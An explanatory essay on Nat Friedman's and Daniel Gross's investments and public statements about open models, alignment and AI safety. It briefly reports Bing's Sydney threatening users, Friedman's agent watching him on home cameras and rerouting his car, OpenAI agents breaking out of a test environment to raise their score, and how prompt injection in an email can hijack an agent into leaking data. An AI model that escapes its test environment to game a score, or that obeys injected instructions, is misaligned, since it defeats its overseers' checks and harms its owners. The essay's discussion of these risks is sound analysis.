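Each company got $250,000 through an uncapped SAFE, an investment that converts to shares at a later funding round with no ceiling on the price. At a valuation of $10 million in that round, $250,000 buys roughly 2.5 per cent of the company, but at $100 million it buys only about 0.25 per cent. With a $10 million cap, the investors would have got roughly 2.5 per cent in both cases, so the uncapped terms were generous to founders who did well. Friedman and Gross also made separate investments of $1 million to $100 million each, and a small stake on easy terms was presumably a good way to meet companies early.

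Microsoft for Startups (2023) gave each company in the programme's second round $350,000 in Azure cloud credits, more than the cash investment. OpenAI and Cohere, which also sells language models, each added $50,000 in credits. One of Cohere's founders, Aidan Gomez, had received a grant from the earlier programme for a project on cracking ciphers.

Friedman and Gross put $10 million into AI Grant, according to the same AI Grant page. That would fund 40 companies at the standard sum, and the 26 in the first batch would have taken $6.5 million. Granted AI, a grants directory, still lists the $10 million figure, but the total is probably higher if later batches were as large as the first.

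AI Grant continued its gifts for open-source work alongside its investments. In 2023 it also offered people training open-source models time on the Andromeda Cluster, a large group of AI processors that Friedman and Gross had set up for start-ups. The offer addressed the cost of training, the one thing Friedman thought might keep models in a few hands. AI Grant gave money away for infrastructure and took shares in applications, a split that also fits what Friedman had told Patel about open source.

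None of the 26 companies in the first batch mentions alignment in its description. They include Perplexity, which answers questions, the code editor Cursor, and firms making product photos, voiceovers and AI friends for the chat service Discord. Among the early projects listed by AI Grant, the closest to alignment work is Sarah Newman's series of thought experiments about human values in imagined AI futures. Alex Wang's project addressed a different safety problem, protecting people from face recognition. By March 2023, Friedman was complaining that nobody was building alignment tools in the open. There is little sign in these lists that AI Grant was funding such work, though one-line descriptions leave a lot out.

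### "Many eyes" and old bugs

Open-source programmers say that many eyes make all bugs shallow, meaning that if enough people look at the code, someone will find the mistake. In April 2026 Friedman told the Stripe audience that his side had once believed code had to be open to be really secure. But AI models had just found decades-old bugs in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, two operating-system projects whose code anyone can read.

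He expected defenders to gain in the end, though he said stuff would get "hacked constantly" in the meantime. Companies used to hire people occasionally to attack their software and report the holes. Now they can have models do this all night and hold back a release until the models stop finding any.

This depends on who has the models and who can pay for them. Friedman was talking about firms that can afford them, but volunteers who maintain small open-source projects often can't, and an attacker's model can read their code as easily as their own model could. Access was also uneven. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026 that the government thought Anthropic's Mythos was good enough at developing exploits to be a national security risk. The White House opposed a plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Everyone else had to defend themselves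 with weaker models, at least until similar ones spread.

The old bugs don't show that closed code is safer, since outsiders can't look for old bugs in it. But the saying applies much less well to open models than to open code. Nobody can read weights like code, so people have to find a dangerous tendency by testing, and releasing a corrected version doesn't fix the copies already in circulation.

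### Meta's position and the law

Gross has said much less about open models. At the Stripe event, Patrick Collison let the two men choose between discussing idolatry, the appearance of data centres, and open-source models. Gross chose data centres, and talked about whether companies spending so much on industrial buildings should make them beautiful, for the good of "the human soul". He noted that the question hadn't been in his briefing, so his choice is weak evidence of his opinion on open models. Friedman didn't go back to open models either.

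Meta has a public position on open models, but there is no good reason to credit it to either man. In July 2026 Meta signed a joint statement asking American policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and let users control their own data. The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They responded that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

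Lichtenberg counted about 25 signatories and noted that OpenAI was absent. A day later, Xinhua counted 32, including OpenAI, which had probably signed in between.

That August, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that superintelligence, meaning AI "beyond human capacity", should be distributed widely. He called a balance of power the foundation of safety. His plans include a personal agent for everyone, free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. A company can provide all of that without releasing any weights. But Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, called the Muse models that Meta announced in September "open source". Albergotti didn't mention a licence, so we can't tell from the label alone what people may download or how they may use it.

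Neither Friedman nor Gross appears to have said publicly whether the law should restrict open models. They had an obvious occasion in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Opponents told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would stifle open-source AI, and he vetoed it. The 228 people who signed *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* include start-up founders, investors and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, but not Friedman or Gross. Many people who disliked the bill didn't sign the letter, so the absence of their names doesn't show what Friedman and Gross thought of the bill.

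## What they have said about safety and alignment

Near the end of the March 2023 interview, Patel read Friedman a question from Twitter. The questioner wrote that Friedman seemed to put money into both capabilities and alignment, which they thought made sense only under "a very small set of beliefs", and asked for his reasoning.

The challenge was fair, because someone who thinks AI will probably end in disaster shouldn't fund stronger AI, and someone who sees no danger has little reason to fund alignment research. Funding both makes sense for a person who thinks that the danger is real but small, that alignment research can reduce it, and that their other investments don't add more danger than the research removes.

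Friedman began by doubting that capabilities and alignment were opposing forces. Capabilities might turn out to be very important for alignment, he said, and alignment for capabilities. Earlier in the interview he had given an example of alignment helping capabilities, though he didn't call it one. He had compared a newly trained model to crude oil, and said people hadn't known how good GPT-3 was until OpenAI trained it to follow instructions for ChatGPT. Part of that extra training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. It made the model do more of what users intended and also made it far more useful. Friedman gave no example of capabilities helping alignment, but one plausible example is that a model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it.

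He then said AI could bring tremendous benefits but carried a "small chance of really bad outcomes". He put no number on the chance and acknowledged that some people thought it was large. He expected any solutions to be mostly technical, "probably a piece of code and a readme file". The readme would contain instructions for developers to use this code if they wanted an aligned AI, along with what to avoid doing.

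That led him to complain that there was no open-source technical alignment community. He saw a lot of public philosophising, while alignment researchers kept a lot of their research private because they believed they shouldn't release it. He predicted that for a while there would be plenty of open-source work on capabilities and none on alignment, and said this was why he wanted to put some money into people working on alignment.

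This covers most of the beliefs the questioner asked about, but Friedman didn't say why he thought his own investments in capabilities added little to the danger.

### Sydney

Friedman's example was a chatbot code-named Sydney that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine a month earlier, and that had threatened some users. He said Microsoft had essentially released an unaligned AI, and that people were asking who could put a leash on such a thing if Microsoft couldn't. He thought the episode would make more people interested in alignment. Patel said the threats had only made Sydney more lovable.

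The behavior of Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, supports Friedman's view that the problem is technical. Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to want a polite chatbot, so it probably didn't know how to make one reliably. But Microsoft also chose when to release Sydney, a decision it would have faced even with better alignment tools.

Friedman thought the only reason Sydney wasn't scary was that it "wasn't hooked up to anything", and that it might have been scary if it could have used a company's personnel systems or posted jobs on a site for gig workers. According to Stripe's transcript, by January 2026 he had connected his OpenClaw agent to the cameras in his house and given it his blood tests. It concluded that he was dehydrated, and he told it to do whatever it took to make him drink water. One day it told him that it could see him on the camera, ordered him to go to the kitchen and drink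 a bottle of water, and said it would watch. When he did, it sent him a picture of himself drinking with the message "Good job".

A few days later the agent changed the route of Friedman's self-driving Tesla so he could buy a magnesium supplement. John Collison joked that Friedman had built the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal. Friedman told both stories with delight, but acknowledged that other people might not want the experience.

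### Open alignment work in 2023

Friedman's claim that no open alignment community existed was too strong. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had met on Discord, was doing research in public and had just decided to become a non-profit institute. In its announcement, EleutherAI said it had trained large models because researchers needed models they could examine and few others were releasing any. Now that others were releasing them, it could study the subjects it had wanted the models for, including alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Louis Castricato had left EleutherAI to start another lab, CarperAI, which worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

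Friedman knew about EleutherAI because he was helping to fund it. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists him among the new institute's funders and names Curtis Huebner as its head of alignment. LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*, a copy of a TechCrunch report from the same month as the Patel interview, also names Friedman as a backer. Neither article mentions Gross.

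He may have meant that nobody was releasing practical alignment tools, which is easier to defend. EleutherAI had produced 28 papers and 10 codebases in 18 months, but the work it highlighted was mostly about building models, and it said it was planning further alignment projects. If so, he was funding the work he had told Patel was missing.

Since then EleutherAI has released Pythia, a family of models with copies saved at many points in training, so that researchers can see when a behaviour first appears. It also maintains the Evaluation Harness, which it describes as the standard tool for measuring open models, and has a research programme on the safety of open-weight models. The gap Friedman described has therefore narrowed, but Pythia and the Evaluation Harness are tools for studying models, and a developer can't make an AI aligned just by installing them.

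### Conjecture and the case for secrecy

Friedman and Gross had both backed Conjecture, an alignment company, a year before the interview. Leahy (2022) named them among its venture investors in *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, along with the Collison brothers and others, but didn't say how much each invested. Pablo dates the announcement to 8 April 2022 in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two of Conjecture's three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had also founded EleutherAI.

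Conjecture's policy was "non-disclosure-by-default", and it didn't plan to release its models by default either. So Friedman had invested in the kind of closed alignment work that he was complaining about by March 2023. His investment doesn't show that he approved of the policy, because the founders kept complete control of the company and had told investors they never wanted to give it up.

When a reader asked about the policy, Leahy replied that anyone doing serious alignment work on current kinds of models was almost guaranteed to come across ideas that increase capabilities. He added that one could argue many models were held back by their lack of alignment, so even small advances might make them more powerful. Friedman had made nearly the same observation but found it reassuring, while Leahy thought it called for caution. If alignment research makes models more useful, publishing it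 gives more useful models to everyone, including people who don't care about safety.

RLHF shows why this is hard to settle. It made chatbots better behaved, but it also helped turn a model few people had heard of into a product that became popular faster than OpenAI expected. Someone who thinks the world needs more time before very powerful AI arrives could reasonably count that as a loss.

Leahy also pointed out that nobody can take information back once it has spread. His policy allowed publication after a review, and he planned to ask outside alignment researchers for their opinion of each piece. Other groups took up the idea, including Orthogonal, an alignment group. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, called Conjecture's policy "a sensible precedent" and thought unlisted posts were a reasonable default for her group's work. So Friedman was right that some alignment researchers withheld their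 work on principle.

Friedman's best reply is that if developers publish their methods for making models stronger but alignment researchers keep their own methods secret, people who build on open models get the capabilities without the protection. This argument is most convincing for techniques that mainly make a model safer and much less convincing for those that mainly make it more useful, a distinction Friedman didn't make.

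### Whether code is enough

A readme works only if people follow it. Friedman allowed that the answer would be partly "prescriptive", but he didn't say who would make developers use the code or what should happen to those who refused. With an open-weight model, a user who dislikes the safety training can often remove it with further training. Signatories of the 2026 letter on pacing AI development think competition stops any one lab from slowing down alone, and better code wouldn't change that.

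Alignment also doesn't settle whose intentions the AI should serve. A perfectly obedient system is dangerous if it belongs to someone who wants to do harm. Zuckerberg, whose company Friedman had joined, gave a political answer to this problem. He defended a balance of power, arguing that hoping for an absolute power to provide benevolently for humanity has not led to safe outcomes in the past. But spreading AI widely doesn't help much if nobody can control the systems they have been given.

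Friedman's claim is more convincing if read as a claim about what is necessary, because a law can require companies to align their models but can't provide a method for doing it.

### Gross and SSI

Most of the evidence for Gross's views on safety comes from his year at Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Hetzner (2024) reported that Sutskever announced the company in June 2024 with Gross and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague of Sutskever's, as co-founders. The founding note on SSI's website, about 200 words long, calls superintelligence "within reach" and describes building a safe version as the most important technical problem of our time. The company would have "one goal and one product".

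The founders wrote that they would approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems. They planned to make their systems more capable as quickly as they could, "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They also said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. This is close to what Friedman had told Patel. Gross signed the note jointly, so it shows what he was willing to endorse, but not which sentences he wrote.

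It is hard to tell whether safety is "ahead" of capabilities, because developers can measure many capabilities with tests but have no agreed safety score to compare with the results. Even SSI's own researchers would have to rely on judgement to decide when to slow down. The note includes no method, no test and no result that would make the company stop.

Sutskever was more specific about safety. GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence* quotes him as saying "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", internet companies' term for moderating what users post. He also told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. The nuclear comparison is demanding because inspectors visit nuclear plants and operators have to report accidents, while SSI's note offered outsiders no comparable way to check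 its work.

Gross's public remarks were mainly about money and time. According to The Information, he told Bloomberg in June 2024 that, of all the problems SSI faced, "raising capital is not going to be one of them". By September the company had raised $1 billion, at a valuation that Fudzilla's *Safe superintelligence raises a billion* (2024) put at $5 billion. NFDG was one of the investors, so Friedman had a financial interest in SSI too.

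When the funding became public, Gross told Reuters that SSI wanted investors who respected its mission, "to make a straight shot to safe superintelligence", and in particular its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing its product to market (Business Day, 2024). If the product was the superintelligence itself, as Sutskever had said, Gross was suggesting that it might be ready for sale in about two years, though he was explaining why investors had to be patient and may not have meant it as a forecast.

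The subjects Gross discussed fit his job. Fudzilla reported that he was responsible for computing power and fundraising, while Sutskever was chief scientist and Levy principal scientist. It would be a mistake to credit Gross with any technical ideas the company had about safety.

SSI's plan also conflicts with Friedman's belief that people learn by releasing things and watching what happens. A company with no product before superintelligence gets no user complaints and doesn't see the odd failures that appear across millions of conversations. SSI's defenders could answer that some first failures can't be undone, and that a company with nothing to sell has less reason to hurry.

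### Gross's departure

Gross left Safe Superintelligence after about a year. Sutskever told staff and investors on 3 July, in a message reproduced in the company's *Updates* (2025), that Gross's time there "has been winding down" and that he had officially left on 29 June. Sutskever thanked Gross for his early contributions, gave no reason for the departure and became chief executive. He added that the company was flattered by talk of buyers but wanted to see its work through.

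Gross gave no reason in his farewell either, at least in the part that CTech quoted. He said he was honoured to have helped get SSI off the ground and expected "miracles to follow". The obvious explanation is that Meta hired him, SSI's chief executive, after failing to buy the company. Neither man's statement suggests that they disagreed about safety. Still, Gross had asked investors to support a couple of years of research without a product, and he left halfway through for a company that sells advertising and releases AI products.

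SSI had disclosed almost nothing about its methods by then. Fortune (2025) wrote that February that little was known about the company beyond its stated aim. That November, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, put SSI's total funding at $3 billion and said little else was known about it. SSI may have good reasons for secrecy, including Leahy's, but outsiders can't tell whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities, or whether it has made much progress on either. SSI is another example of Friedman and Gross funding alignment work done in private.

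### Safe first or powerful first

By April 2026 the two were discussing safety mainly as a property of products. John Collison asked how anyone could sell consumers an agent that can run any code. Friedman said a company could start with a perfectly safe product and slowly add abilities, or start with one that can do anything and slowly make it safer. He thought "the market has pretty much spoken" in favor of the second approach.

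His evidence was that everyone he knew ran coding agents with the permission checks off, though he admitted he didn't know the figures for users in general. His acquaintances are unusual, and many of them can repair what an agent breaks. A market also reflects only the risks that buyers notice and bear themselves. If someone's agent leaks a friend's private messages, the harm falls on the friend, who never chose the powerful version.

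Friedman described adding safety to a powerful product as trying to "climb the nines", meaning to raise reliability from 99 per cent to 99.9 and so on. These gains matter because agents take many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent a step, the chance is about 90 per cent.

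This arithmetic covers accidents, but Friedman worried most about attacks. He said even the most advanced models were still "trivially prompt injectable". In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. The model receives its owner's request and the email as one stream of text, and it may follow the attacker's instructions as though they came from its owner. Friedman said he could take over someone's agent with a well-crafted message and have it send him their personal information or redirect their car. Even if an agent handles 999 out of 1,000 emails correctly, that offers little protection against an attacker who deliberately sends the kind it mishandles.

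As a precaution, he kept his agent away from any inbox that strangers can write to. That blocks one way for strangers' text to reach the agent, but it also rules out much of what people would want a personal assistant for, and the agent still takes in strangers' text if it reads web pages. When he called current agents unsafe, he was describing a flaw that his group at Meta had to deal with before it could release an agent.

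Speaking about customers, Gross said consumers would decide for themselves "how edgy they want to be", but business adoption of AI had started "getting rate limited on safety" in the first quarter of 2026. He said people who ran large companies were suddenly afraid. He based this on conversations, and didn't give figures or say what they feared. His remark qualifies Friedman's, because large companies are part of the market too, and by Gross's account many of them were waiting for something safer.

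If Gross is right, a company that makes its agents safer will sell more of them, which gives some support to Friedman's old idea that alignment helps capabilities. But commercial pressure has limits, because customers will pay to prevent only failures that they can see and that would cost them money.

### Losing control

Prompt injection is dangerous because an outsider can take control of an agent. The fear about superintelligence is that nobody could control it, including the people who built it. Preventing prompt injection wouldn't solve that problem, because an agent that ignored every hostile email might still pursue its task in ways its owner never wanted. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment to get a better score, though no attacker had told them to.

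Alexandr Wang, whom Friedman had joined in leading Meta Superintelligence Labs, made the clearest statement about loss of control from Meta's AI leadership. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that Wang posted it in November, after an Anthropic employee announced that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of an AI a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and said it was lazy to treat the industry's default path as inevitable.

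Friedman had forecast the same self-improvement to the Collisons seven months earlier, but he talked about how fast it would go. When Patrick Collison asked how weird the singularity would be, Friedman said "pretty weird", with periods of chaos, and gave software getting hacked as an example.
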